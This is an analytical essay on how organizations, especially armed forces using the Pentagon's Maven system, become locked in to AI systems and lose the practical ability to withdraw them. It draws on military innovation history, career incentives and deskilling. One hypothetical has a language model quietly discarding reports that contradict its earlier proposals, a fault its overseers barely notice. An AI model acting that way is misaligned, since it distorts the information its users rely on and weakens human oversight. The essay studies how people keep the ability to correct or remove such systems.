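# Organizational lock-in and the reversibility of deploying powerful AI systems

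## What it means to withdraw an AI system

Organizational lock-in occurs when an organization has adjusted to a system in ways that make it too slow or too costly to stop using it. These adjustments are mostly ordinary: staff move to other jobs because the system now does theirs, the budget assumes the savings, and colleagues elsewhere come to expect results at the new speed. With an AI system, this becomes a safety problem because a serious fault may be discovered only after people depend on the system, and by then the organization may be unable to stop using it.

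Strictly, withdrawing an AI system means ending its use and returning its work to people or older equipment. Practical reversibility is the degree to which an organization can do that soon enough to be useful and at a bearable loss. Much of the evidence on when practical reversibility disappears, and what preserves it, comes from armed services, which have long adopted new machines and reorganized around them. Military innovation studies developed from the study of that history, and the field explains when and how armed services make major changes in the way they fight.

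### Four ways to stop

"Pulling" an AI system may mean any of four things. The least drastic is returning to an earlier version. This helps when an update introduced the fault, and staff need little adjustment because they used the earlier version recently.

Withdrawing an AI system permanently returns its work to people, which distinguishes it from substitution and suspension. Substitution replaces the system with another that does the same work. This can fix a fault specific to one model or end a dispute with one supplier, but it doesn't fix weaknesses that competing models share or bring back the people who used to do the work. Suspension temporarily stops use while someone investigates or repairs a fault. Somebody has to do the work in the meantime, or the work has to wait, so a long suspension makes much the same demands as a withdrawal.

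Official announcements tend not to distinguish between replacing an AI system and doing without one. When the Pentagon ordered Claude, a language model made by the company Anthropic, off its networks in 2026, it was also signing up other companies' models, so the order was a substitution. Whether it succeeds or fails is therefore little evidence of whether the military could manage without any language model.

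### The Maven Smart System

Claude's most prominent military use was inside the Maven Smart System, software that the data-analysis company Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense. The system grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in 2017 to bring AI to the armed forces. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how Maven gathers drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents onto a single map. Image-recognition models mark possible targets. A user can check a target, compare the aircraft or weapons that could strike it, and order the strike from the same screen. The system also uses language models to answer questions in plain English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action.

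Military use of Maven has grown fast. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports a Pentagon official's count of about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. During the American air war against Iran, which fell between those dates, military users went through 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, according to Breaking Defense. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems. These figures don't prove that the military could not stop using Maven. To establish that, one would have to know whether the older systems still run and whether anyone remembers how to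 work them.

In military usage, a service is a branch, such as the Army or the Navy, that recruits, trains and equips forces. Doctrine is a service's official account of how its forces are to fight, and force structure is the number, size and composition of its units. A program of record is a US defense program with its own continuing place in the budget plan. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) describes the March 2026 memo in which the deputy defense secretary ordered that Maven become one. Security authorization is an official's formal approval for software to run on a particular network.

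### A headquarters that cannot go back

In a hypothetical military headquarters, a hundred analysts read 2,000 intelligence reports a day, twenty each, and propose targets from them. The headquarters then brings in a language model to sort the reports and propose the targets, and the model does this well. Over two years, the number of reports grows to 10,000 a day, partly because other units learn that the headquarters can handle more. Eighty of the analysts move to other work, and the other twenty check the model's proposals.

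The reported staff savings from Maven are larger than these. CSIS cites an assessment of Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Exercises are easier than war, so the comparison may overstate the savings, but even a much smaller saving would leave a commander with people to reassign.

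Suppose an analyst discovers that the model tends to discard reports that contradict its own earlier proposals. The commander has the authority to stop using it, since no law, contract or superior forbids it, and the technical means, since an administrator can cut off access in minutes. But the commander no longer has practical reversibility. At the old pace, the twenty remaining analysts can read 400 reports a day, or 4 percent of the flow. Even if the other eighty came back tomorrow with their skills intact, the full hundred would cover only one report in five. The commander could still give the order, but almost all the reports would go unread. In the middle of a war, many commanders would probably leave the model running and tell the staff to watch for the fault.

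Exit time and exit cost measure how hard it is to withdraw a system. Exit time runs from the order to stop until people are again doing the work adequately without the system. Exit cost is the money spent and the performance lost because of the withdrawal. Both depend on the fallback, meaning the people, equipment and procedures that can take over when the system stops. Exit time also depends heavily on what counts as adequate. If the commander's superiors would accept 2,000 reports a day, as they did two years earlier, the exit time is however long it takes to bring back eighty analysts and retrain them. If they insist on 10,000, recalling the old staff will never be enough. The tolerable loss varies too, since a headquarters can get through a few months of reduced output in peacetime that would be disastrous in wartime.

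Replacing an AI system can be slow even when swapping the model is easy. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir who called it "simple to swap out the models". The rest of the work took longer because technicians had to detach each integration piece by piece, the replacement had to pass security reviews, and staff who had learned by trial and error where Claude went wrong had to learn how a different model behaved. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told the magazine that on the Pentagon's systems even installing Microsoft Office "takes months and months and months". Withdrawing a system without replacing it with another model also requires finding people to do its work.

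Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make a similar distinction for a whole civilization. They argue that handing decisions to AI need not be permanent as long as people can still overrule the system, have a replacement for it, and keep institutions that can change the terms. The invented headquarters can still overrule its model but has no replacement for it.

### Why each round of use favors the next

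Nobody at the headquarters chose to give up the ability to go back. Economists explain such outcomes by increasing returns, in which each use of a thing makes the next use more attractive. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist Brian Arthur (1983) imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may pick either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone else joins it, and small rewards for driving on the other side would probably change nothing. The process is path-dependent, meaning that its outcome depends on the order of earlier choices as well as on present conditions. The published version of the model, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), shows that an economy can settle in this way on a technology that is not the best available.

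Puffert's survey *Path Dependence* reproduces a set of payoffs from Arthur's article. Each figure is what the next adopter gets from a technique, given how many have already adopted it.

| Previous adoptions of the technique | 0 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from technique A | 10 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| Payoff from technique B | 4 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 31 |

Suppose adopters choose between two options, A and B, one at a time, and each takes the one with the higher payoff at that moment. The first adopter would get 10 from A or 4 from B, and so chooses A. That choice raises A's payoff a little and leaves B's at 4, so every later adopter has even more reason to choose A. If they had all chosen B, its payoff after 30 adoptions would have equaled A's after the same number, and after 90 it would have been 31, compared with 19 for A. No one starts the move to B because the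 first to choose it would get less than they would from A.

Leaving A also gets harder over time. A bonus of just over 6 would have persuaded the first adopter to choose B. After 90 adoptions of A, the bonus has to exceed 15, and B, which has no adoptions yet, would need 50 to match A's current return of 19.

For the headquarters, each adoption represents a month's work, A is the language model, and B is a well-trained staff with better tools. Each month with the model makes the headquarters better at using it, while the other method doesn't improve. The real position is probably worse than the one in the table, because an unused technique keeps its starting value in Arthur's figures, whereas analysts who stop reading reports lose skill.

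Arthur was describing many separate buyers in a market, and a headquarters is a single organization with someone in charge. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009), in *Organizational Path Dependence*, carried the idea across. They describe an open phase in which the organization could still go several ways, a second phase in which self-reinforcing processes narrow the choice, and finally lock-in. Four mechanisms do the narrowing:

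- Coordination: people who follow the same routine find it cheaper to deal with one another. Strike planners at the headquarters arrange their day around the hour when the model's proposals arrive.
- Complementarity: some practices are worth more together than apart. New sensors look like a good purchase because the model can read what they send.
- Learning: staff get faster and make fewer mistakes with the tool they use, and starting again with another looks steadily less appealing.
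- Adaptive expectations: people take up what they expect others to take up. Junior officers learn the model because they assume that everyone soon will.

Maven's users already seem to be adjusting in this way. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that once operational units receive the software, they take the existing process and "reconstruct it". Harper reports the remark as praise.

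Lock-in inside an organization is rarely total. Sydow and colleagues compare it to a corridor, in which people can still vary what they do within limits. The headquarters can rewrite its instructions to the model, tighten the human checks or switch to a different model, yet still be unable to work without one. A later restatement, *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence* (Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch, 2020), also separates lock-in from a "rationality shift", the change of circumstances that makes a useful pattern harmful. The headquarters may have lost the ability to work without a model a year before anyone found the fault, and the model would have looked like a success all that time. So an organization that waits for trouble before checking how dependent it is will usually check too late.

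The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, whose critique Puffert sets out, doubted that damaging lock-in is common. They argued that people who can see ahead and coordinate will steer away from inferior outcomes. On this view, people who stay with an apparently inferior option usually do so because they would lose more than they gained by leaving, which makes staying efficient.

The case of a headquarters seems to support the critics, since a commander can coordinate everyone by order. Sydow and colleagues grant that hierarchy helps but doubt that an order is often enough, because informal routines continue despite it. Puffert answers that foresight is typically poor in the cases at issue. This seems right for AI faults, since a headquarters that had foreseen the fault would presumably have kept more of its analysts. The critics' point about costs is harder to dismiss. For a commander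 with no fallback left, keeping a faulty model may be the rational choice, which is a reason to act before the fallback is gone. The critics' objections also call for a stricter standard of proof. Long use alone does not show lock-in, and Sydow and colleagues themselves ask for evidence of a better course that the organization cannot take.

### Dependence on a supplier

Vendor lock-in, or dependence on one supplier, is the more familiar complaint, and switching suppliers can fix it. In remarks quoted by CSIS, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" for its AI and promised that this would not happen again. Maven depends on two suppliers, the company that makes the language model and Palantir, which makes the platform around it. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that if Maven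 became the military's central command system, Palantir's position would be secure "for a decade".

Competition among suppliers would ease both problems but would not reduce organizational lock-in. Suppose the hypothetical headquarters had four approved models from four companies and could switch between them in an afternoon. It could bargain hard on price and drop any model that misbehaved, but it would still have only twenty analysts for 10,000 reports a day. The spare models might even deepen its dependence, because they would prevent the occasional outages that give analysts a reason to stay in practice.

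## How armed services reorganize around a new technology

The hypothetical headquarters came to depend on its model over two years without anyone planning it. Whole armed services change more slowly and usually on purpose, and scholars have argued since the 1980s about what causes them to change. The causes matter for withdrawing a system, because many of the people and pressures that led a service to adopt it will still be there when someone proposes removing it.

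### Four explanations of military change

In a 2006 review of research on military innovation, Adam Grissom sorted explanations into four schools, which attribute change to civilian intervention, rivalry between services, rivalry within a service, and culture. Griffin (2017) follows the same order in *Military Innovation Studies*.

The first school goes back to Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), a study of Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. Posen thought that services left to themselves mostly carry on as before. Change begins when a foreign threat alarms political leaders into examining military plans they would normally leave to officers. Since civilians rarely know enough to redesign a service, they work with "mavericks", officers whose unconventional ideas their superiors have resisted. One of his examples is Fighter Command, which defended Britain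 against air attack in 1940. If Posen is right, political leaders could also force a service to give up a system. But they would have to fear the system more than the enemy, and a foreign threat usually makes them want more of it.

Other scholars emphasize competition between services for missions and money. A service may adopt a new weapon partly to keep another service from owning it, and historians have explained several American missile programs of the Cold War this way. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* adds that this rivalry makes expectations too high, as do program managers who overstate their prospects to win funds. A service that adopted a system for these reasons will hesitate to withdraw it even if it works badly, since a rival could take over the mission and the budget.

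Stephen Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1991) places the source of change inside the service and gives civilians a much smaller part. Rosen argued that peacetime change comes from respected senior officers who decide that the world has changed and develop a new "theory of victory", an account of what the next war will be like and how to win it. They turn the theory into specific tasks that units can practice. Then they open a promotion path so that young officers who specialize in those tasks can rise to high command, as American naval aviators did. This can take a generation, because those officers first have to climb the ranks. Of the four explanations, this one comes closest to describing lock-in, because by the time the new path has produced its first admirals and generals, the people with the authority to withdraw the technology owe their careers to it.

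The cultural school explains change by what officers believe about war and themselves. In Elizabeth Kier's account of interwar France, army officers were convinced that short-service conscripts could do little except defend, so the army settled on a defensive doctrine when politicians cut the term of service to a year. Theo Farrell and Terry Terriff, whose work Griffin summarizes, found that such beliefs change when senior leaders set out to reshape them, when a shock discredits them, or when a service copies a foreign one it admires. Culture can also keep a new system in place if officers trained on it stop taking the older method seriously.

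These explanations can apply to the same case. A civilian deputy secretary ordered that Maven become a program of record while operational units were rebuilding their procedures around it.

Grissom pointed out that all four schools look mainly at change from the top. Much of the research since then has followed soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan who changed their methods on their own. Griffin cites Sergio Catignani's finding, from a study of the British army, that skillful improvisation in the field can reduce the pressure on the institution to learn. The same could happen with a faulty AI model. Analysts who learn which of its proposals to ignore will keep the work going, and the commander who could withdraw the model may never hear that anything is wrong.

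Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, proposed "adoption-capacity theory" to explain why some militaries adopt an innovation faster than others. Speed depends on what the innovation costs and on how much the organization must change internally to use it at scale, as Steckler (2026) summarizes the theory in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Software that runs on existing networks is cheap to try compared with an aircraft carrier, but using it fully means changing who does what.

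Horowitz was explaining adoption, but abandoning a technology also takes money and organizational change. Ending a contract at least frees some money. The internal changes are harder to undo, because the organization has to reorganize again to restore the old arrangement after some of the people who understood it have left.

### How an innovation can weaken a service

Scholars built these theories almost entirely on changes that worked. Grissom noticed that researchers in practice counted a reform as an innovation only if it made a force fight better. In his dissertation *Military Magic*, Kuo instead asks when a peacetime change makes a service worse at fighting. He defines innovation as a new, established technique for turning a service's resources into success at its missions. The Australian Army Research Centre, which has adopted this definition, points out that even a change that looks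 purely technological brings a new operating concept and organization.

Kuo's theory begins with a gap between what a government asks of a service and the resources it gives that service. If only commitments grow, or only resources shrink, the service is under pressure but can still experiment patiently. The dangerous case is when both happen at once. Officers then doubt that their service can do its job at all, and they start listening to radical proposals that promise far more fighting power for less money.

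Desperation also leads officers to accept weak evidence, find reasons to dismiss critics, and put the new capability into units before anyone has tested it properly. With no spare money, they pay for it by cutting back older capabilities. In Kuo's account, this step does the lasting damage because the older methods covered weaknesses that nobody had needed to think about for years. When war comes, the new capability can't accomplish the missions alone, the enemy exploits what the service has given up, and combat units have to recover the old methods while fighting.

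In Kuo's theory, the gap drives the gamble. The hypothetical headquarters developed a similar gap, between its workload and its staff, only after it adopted the model. Because the model worked well, the headquarters received more reports and released staff. An AI system may therefore be able to create the kind of gap Kuo describes in an organization that was under no great strain when it adopted the system.

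### British and German tanks, 1919–1942

Kuo argues that the British and German armies had both innovated before the 1940 campaign in France, and that the British army was the more radical. Tuck (2023), a specialist in land warfare at King's College London, follows him. Their account nearly reverses the familiar one, in which Germany won because its army had embraced the tank and Britain lost because its conservative generals had not.

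After the First World War the British army had too many commitments and very few resources. It shrank from 3.5 million men at the Armistice to about 350,000 two years later, while the empire it defended had grown to a quarter of the world's land. It also had to fight an insurgency in Ireland and, from 1925, back a treaty guaranteeing the borders between Germany, France and Belgium. In 1919 the cabinet told the services to assume there would be no great war for ten years, and the government kept renewing that assumption until 1932. In three years of the mid-1920s alone, the army's budget fell by a quarter.

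J. F. C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart, two writers who had served as officers, proposed a solution. A force consisting almost entirely of tanks would drive around the enemy's front and wreck the headquarters and communications behind it. Infantry and artillery would follow and occupy the ground. Fuller estimated that one such division would be worth at least four existing ones, which must have appealed to an army in that position.

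The proposal meant giving up a method that had worked. In 1918 the army had broken through German defenses by combining its arms. Heavy guns silenced the enemy's artillery, and infantry advanced behind a moving curtain of shellfire with tanks in support. The method was slow, expensive and difficult to coordinate.

The army tested the new idea in 1927, when it formed an experimental mechanized brigade, the first in the world, and set it to seize high ground against an infantry division and a brigade of horsed cavalry. The infantry marched overnight and got there first. The following year, a reinforced infantry division fought the armored force and its attached cavalry to a draw. The brigade lacked suitable vehicles because money was short, so the exercises could not have proved much either way. Liddell Hart concluded that the 1928 force had disappointed because it mixed armored and unarmored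 vehicles, and that the solution was a purer tank force. He later complained that umpires overrated anti-tank guns, which they represented with flags because real guns were expensive.

In a 1934 exercise, a tank brigade fighting alongside infantry and mechanized artillery lost to an infantry division that had blocked its retreat with mines and guns. The Royal Tank Corps blamed the commander and, as with other bad results, did not question its central idea about tanks. Its leaders went on to favor tanks operating on their own, although the exercise had been the army's best chance to develop a balanced mechanized division.

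Critics inside the army had consistently warned that tanks broke down constantly and that even a small high-velocity gun could destroy one. Both points had been true in 1918. The last armored division the army designed before the war had only one infantry battalion. Wartime experience led the army to raise the number to four.

The German army seemed to have worse handicaps. The Treaty of Versailles limited it to 100,000 men and banned tanks. But it had one main task, defending Germany and eventually fighting France and Poland again, and its leaders expected the restrictions to end. They considered two radical schemes of their own, a small professional army that would strike before its enemies could mobilize and a guerrilla war. The generals lost faith in the first after a crisis with France in 1923 cast doubt on its assumptions, and the second failed in exercises between 1927 and 1929. By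 1932 the army had decided to use tanks as one part of a force that also included infantry, artillery and engineers. Most of the army remained old-fashioned, and Tuck notes that it used more horses in the Second World War than the British army had in the First.

The two approaches met in North Africa in 1941. The British lost repeatedly for more than a year, even though they had more tanks, infantry and artillery in almost every battle. The open desert also suited fast armored forces, and Percy Hobart, one of Britain's leading tank enthusiasts, had trained British armored troops there. Two attempts to relieve the besieged port of Tobruk failed in May and June 1941. A third succeeded that winter, but the British lost a great many tanks, and the German commander, Erwin Rommel, captured the port in June 1942.

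Rommel's troops pushed anti-tank guns forward and drew the British tanks onto them. The British had plenty of artillery that could have suppressed those guns, but their gunners had no standard technique for supporting fast-moving tanks. Infantry divisions had also come to rely on British armor to protect them from German armor, so commanders scattered their tanks to guard the infantry during the winter offensive. Infantry with enough artillery later proved able to stop a tank attack without armored support.

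In July 1942 the British began to restore methods they had let lapse. They concentrated their artillery again, gave the infantry more anti-tank guns, and taught tank crews to wait under cover for the enemy to come to them. After a successful defense at Alam Halfa in September, General Bernard Montgomery had about seven weeks to rehearse his army for an attack that closely resembled those of 1918. The Second Battle of El Alamein began on October 23 and took twelve days. It was Britain's first lasting victory on land in the war, and Montgomery's army suffered 13,110 casualties, close to the number he had told his medical services to expect.

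A fair estimate of the exit time is about seventeen months, from the first failed attempt to relieve Tobruk to Montgomery's attack at El Alamein. The last and most intensive retraining took only seven weeks. The army could retrain so quickly because much of the fallback had survived. It still had the guns and the infantry, and some senior officers, including Montgomery, had fought in the First World War. Fuller and Liddell Hart had wanted tanks to take over all the work of the field artillery. If they had fully succeeded, Montgomery would have had to wait for new guns to be made as well as for soldiers to be trained.

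The British also kept their tanks and abandoned only a way of fighting with them. For the headquarters, the equivalent would be keeping the model but putting analysts back to work alongside it. That is easier than a full withdrawal, which would probably have taken the British longer than the seventeen months.

Doctrine's share of the blame for the defeat is debatable. By October 1942 the British had received new American Sherman tanks and Rommel was short of fuel, and either might explain much of the improvement. Kuo can answer that the British had usually outnumbered their opponents in the battles they lost, and that Rommel was in command for most of the period. The German half of the comparison is weaker evidence, because it shows that an army under milder pressure could innovate carefully but not that milder pressure guarantees care.

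Magula, in *The Innovation Gamble*, a dissertation completed in June 2026, attributes the outcome to how the service carried out the change. In eight historical cases, which include both tank armies, Magula asks whether the service tested an idea rigorously before spreading it, and whether one authority controlled the doctrine, equipment and organization that had to change together. Services that skipped the tests or divided the authority tended to reject their innovations later. The British exercises are an awkward fit for this explanation, since the army did hold tests and then discounted them. For someone deploying an AI system, the two explanations suggest different warning signs: a shortage of money and staff when the system is adopted (Kuo), and a trial whose bad results would not have stopped the rollout (Magula).

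### From adoption to withdrawal

Applying this research to the withdrawal of an AI system means extending it, on some points a long way. Magula observes that most accounts of military innovation stop when the service adopts the change. Rosen searched extensively for bad innovations in the US military, but reported that he had found no clear-cut example and that its mistakes all seemed to come from failing to innovate. Kuo disputes this in a dissertation that also uses American evidence, including a comparison of how the Navy and the Air Force prepared for strategic air warfare after 1945 and then performed in Korea. Even so, Rosen's failure to find a clear case after such a thorough search should lower estimates of how often American services have badly over-adopted an innovation.

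Magula comes closest to studying abandonment, by examining which innovations last. But an innovation can last because it works or because the service can no longer abandon it, and a count of lasting innovations includes both kinds. The rejected cases have the opposite bias and probably make withdrawal look more achievable than it is, because the service still had something to go back to.

Posen wrote that neither innovation nor stability deserves to be valued in advance. Tuck cites this remark to argue against what he regards as a military obsession with novelty.

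### Does inertia prevent lock-in?

Many people who know the Pentagon well would say that the danger described so far is the wrong one to worry about. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, sets out eight kinds of barrier to military AI, from technical limits and bureaucracy to culture and weak industry. The Army began developing a new fitness test in 2013 and did not arrive at the current one until 2025. The Pentagon launched the Replicator program in 2023 to deliver thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but it had delivered only hundreds by the deadline. On this view, the Pentagon is nowhere near rebuilding itself around AI, and is more likely to enter a war with China without the tools it needs and with no time left to redesign its doctrine, units and training.

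The drawbacks of precautions strengthen the argument. Keeping old staff and equipment in reserve takes money and attention, and every extra condition on adoption gives a reluctant bureaucracy another reason to delay. Militaries tend to keep old equipment and methods anyway. Tuck mentions Ukrainian soldiers who were still using a Maxim machine gun on iron wheels and said it worked well against massed attacks. If old methods survive by default, militaries don't need special measures to protect them.

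This argument is persuasive for autonomous drones, Steckler's main case, but weaker for software. Steckler says that software-only tools are simpler to build and scale, and Maven's rapid spread in 2026 supports this. He also cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery. According to the official, image-recognition models raised the number of targets from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000. A staff used to 5,000 targets a day would find it very hard to accept fewer than 100. One headquarters can therefore depend completely on the software while the service as a whole has hardly changed.

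However, those figures don't show how much the military would lose by returning to the old pace. Steckler notes that the bombing of Iran, though fast, had trouble producing favorable strategic results. If most of the additional targets contributed little, the military could give them up without losing much. A commander who measures the loss in targets per day may therefore greatly overestimate it.

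Inertia might even make withdrawal harder, if organizations that are slow to adopt a technology are also slow to abandon it. Steckler gives an example from his own service, the Army, which in the mid-2010s began pairing Apache attack helicopters with a drone called the Shadow, partly to make up for the scout helicopters it was retiring. The combination soon proved ineffective. Some units deployed without their Shadows, and one company commander explained that more reliable surveillance aircraft were already available in the theater. The Army nevertheless kept the program until 2025. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron the top aviation battalion, in part for its commitment to the pairing, and it was still publishing praise for the pairing in 2024, months after announcing that the program would end. Steckler blames a culture that promotes people for persisting and reporting success, and that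 gives junior leaders no good way to report failure.

The units were not locked in to the Shadow. They had something better and stopped using the Shadow with little trouble, yet the institution still took about a decade to admit what they already knew. An AI system could combine this delay with lock-in. The headquarters would take years to concede that its model was faulty, and would then find that it could not do the work without it.

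In other cases, slow adoption did not lead to slow abandonment. The British army spent well over a decade developing its tank doctrine and dropped most of it after little more than a year of fighting, and American generals quickly abandoned the Pentomic division, a formation the US Army had designed for nuclear war, as Curran (2022) recounts. The British army seems to have changed course quickly in the desert because the failure was impossible to overlook and it could still return to the older method. Senior commanders could easily overlook the Shadow's failure because no battle depended on it. If a language model discarded contradictory reports, the failure would be even harder to notice, because the evidence would be in reports that nobody had read.

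## Checking dependence in careers and skills

The Army's Shadow drone stayed in service after it stopped being useful, partly because officers earned credit for making it work. A system can become hard to withdraw when officers whose advancement depends on it defend it, and when people who could do the work without it leave or fall out of practice. An auditor can look for signs of both in personnel files and training schedules long before anyone finds a fault in the system.

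### How naval aviators gained a path to command

US naval aviation is the classic case of a new technology gaining its own career path, the step Rosen thought decisive. At the start of the 1920s, officers became admirals by serving on battleships, and naval aviators complained that they had poor prospects and little chance of command.

Congress created a Bureau of Aeronautics in July 1921, and Rear Admiral William Moffett, who came from the traditional Navy, became its first chief. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *March 7 1921*, he held the Medal of Honor and had commanded the battleship *Mississippi*, where aviators experimented with flying wheeled aircraft off a wooden deck above a gun turret. The law required the bureau's chief and at least 70 percent of its officers to be pilots or observers (non-piloting aircrew). Moffett was neither, so the bureau drew up an observer's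 course, which he completed in June 1922. He stayed in the post for twelve years.

A bigger change came in June 1926, when Congress gave command of naval air stations, flying schools and tactical flight units to naval aviators, and reserved command of aircraft carriers for aviators and observers. Including observers mattered because few pilots were senior enough to command a large ship, but an experienced captain could qualify as an observer within months. Some captains became pilots instead. Ernest King, who led the Navy in the Second World War, qualified in 1927 at the age of 48 and took command of the carrier *Lexington* three years later.

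Officers who started as pilots took much longer to rise. John Towers became the Navy's third aviator in 1911, according to Patriots Point's *Naval Aviator 3 John Henry Towers 1911*, and became chief of the bureau in June 1939. National Aviation Hall of Fame's *John Henry Towers* describes him as the first "pioneer naval aviator" to reach flag rank (admiral). He reached it 28 years after he qualified and 13 years after the law on carrier command. King and other late converts to aviation had become admirals before him.

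A service that adopts a new system may therefore have a decade or more in which few of its senior officers owe their careers to it. Withdrawing the system should meet less resistance in those years, although a sponsor like Moffett can defend a program from the start. Later, the career rules can become hard to change. According to PolicyRisk's *Aviation Commands*, which summarizes the statute as of August 2026, a carrier's commander must still be a naval aviator or a naval flight officer, the title that replaced "observer" in 1970. The law now exempts nuclear-powered carriers that have left service for good, which would otherwise need an aviator in command even while awaiting disposal.

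The rule had a sound purpose, since a captain who doesn't understand flying can get aircrew killed. Carriers also proved their worth in the Pacific. But when a group of officers has a stake in a system, the people best qualified to judge a proposal to withdraw it would also lose if it were withdrawn, though their stake is not evidence that the system is bad.

### Drone pilots without a constituency

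The US Air Force came to rely on drones while drone pilots were still struggling to get promoted. GAO, Congress's audit agency, reports in *Air Force* (2014) that the number of drone pilots grew from about 400 in 2008 to about 1,350 in 2013. Yet drone pilots did worse than the average for pilots of other aircraft at 20 of the 24 promotion boards GAO examined from 2006 onward.

Flying drones may not have caused the low promotion rates. Until 2010, the Air Force staffed its drones entirely with pilots borrowed from other aircraft. Squadron commanders chose which pilots to send, and officials told GAO that most sent their less skilled ones, who might have struggled for promotion anyway. GAO criticized the Air Force for never testing whether flying drones affected promotion. Meanwhile, the Air Force had tried to raise the rates directly. From 2008, its secretary instructed promotion boards to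 consider drone pilots' contributions, and in 2012 the service reserved 46 places for them at its professional schools.

In 2010 the Air Force created a separate career field for officers who would fly only drones. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2019) found that drone pilots had been promoted at broadly similar rates to other pilots since 2013, which officials credited mainly to the new field. In 2017, 15 of 20 eligible drone pilots were promoted to lieutenant colonel, as were 75 of 90 fighter pilots. In 2016, one of five eligible drone pilots was promoted to colonel, the next rank, compared with 32 of 51 fighter pilots, though with only five candidates, one decision shifts the drone pilots' rate by 20 percentage points.

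Drone pilots also had fewer of the staff jobs in which the Air Force prepares its future leaders. In 2018, 83 such jobs required a drone pilot, while 330 required a fighter pilot. These jobs made up about 3.5 percent of all drone pilot posts and 8 percent of all fighter pilot posts.

None of this slowed the spread of drones. Between 2013 and 2018 the Air Force's requirement for drone pilots rose by 76 percent, to 2,404, while its requirement for fighter pilots barely changed. Commanders in the field wanted constant surveillance, and their demand didn't depend on having drone pilots among the generals. So even if an auditor finds no senior officers with a stake in an AI system, the organization may still find it hard to do without.

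For withdrawal, the more important figure in the 2019 report is the share of drone pilots who were on temporary assignment and expected to return to their own aircraft. It fell from 42 percent in December 2013 to 17 percent in September 2018. The rest were permanent drone pilots, including some who had converted from other aircraft. The career field that gave drone pilots a fairer chance of promotion also left more of them with no other flying job to return to. A service that wants to treat its AI specialists well will face the same tension between giving them good careers and keeping withdrawal easy.

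### Careers in AI

In December 2025 the US Army announced an officer specialty in artificial intelligence and machine learning (49B). It opened the field first to serving officers, who could apply to transfer from January 2026, and planned to reclassify those it selected by the end of fiscal year 2026. It was also considering a version for warrant officers, who are technical specialists. The Air Force had no such field when *Honchoing AI in the Air Force* (Sweeney, 2025) asked readers to imagine one, with AI engineers serving in fighter squadrons and other units.

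The comparison with naval aviation is imperfect. The 49B officers will be grouped with the Army's operations-research analysts, who mostly advise commanders, whereas the 1926 law put aviators in command of ships. The 49B officers will also start partway up the ranks, so some could become colonels much sooner than Towers became an admiral. But six years after the Air Force created its drone field, fewer than ten drone pilots a year were eligible for colonel. An AI specialty is unlikely to supply many of the Army's senior leaders before the mid-2030s.

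Ordinary officers may acquire a stake in AI before anyone creates a career field for it. A battalion's intelligence officer who produces three times as many reports with a language model will get a better appraisal than a colleague who works without one, and from then on has a reason to defend the model.

Sweeney, an Air Force officer, wants a general to lead the service's adoption of AI for six to ten years. He argues that past military innovations took at least a decade to overcome resistance, while an officer in a typical two-year post spends the first year learning the job and is a lame duck after eighteen months. Besides Moffett, he cites Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear-reactor program for 33 years. This is good advice for getting a technology adopted, but a leader who had spent years promoting it would find it very hard to declare it a failure. An officer on a short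 posting, though, can leave the technology's faults to a successor. A long tenure seems safer if someone outside the leader's chain of command judges whether the system still works.

Specialists could also make it easier to withdraw an AI system. Sweeney proposes that AI engineers "red-team" the way operators use their tools, looking for misuse, bias and unexpected behavior. Officers who are promoted for finding such problems would be valuable to a commander who doubts a model. If the service instead promotes them for the number of applications they put into use, they will have good reason not to look for problems.

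### Losing the skill

People's careers affect whether they argue for a system, and their skills affect whether they could replace it. An organization can lose those skills without noticing. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish overreliance, such as accepting a wrong answer on a particular occasion, from overdependence, a lasting habit of letting the system do work that people could do themselves. Either can occur without the other. An analyst who catches every error in the model's proposals might still forget how to build a proposal from raw reports.

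Losing some skills hardly matters. Few people regret that calculators made them slower at mental arithmetic, because calculators are reliable and the skill is narrow. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that language models are different, because they are not yet reliable across the tasks people give them and the skills at risk include the judgment needed to evaluate their answers. Someone who loses that judgment becomes less able to do the work alone and less likely to notice when the model does it badly.

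The most-discussed measurement of this effect comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and the share of examinations that find at least one is a standard measure of quality. In late 2021, four Polish centers introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) compared examinations that doctors performed without the software in the three months before it was introduced with those they performed without it in the three months after.

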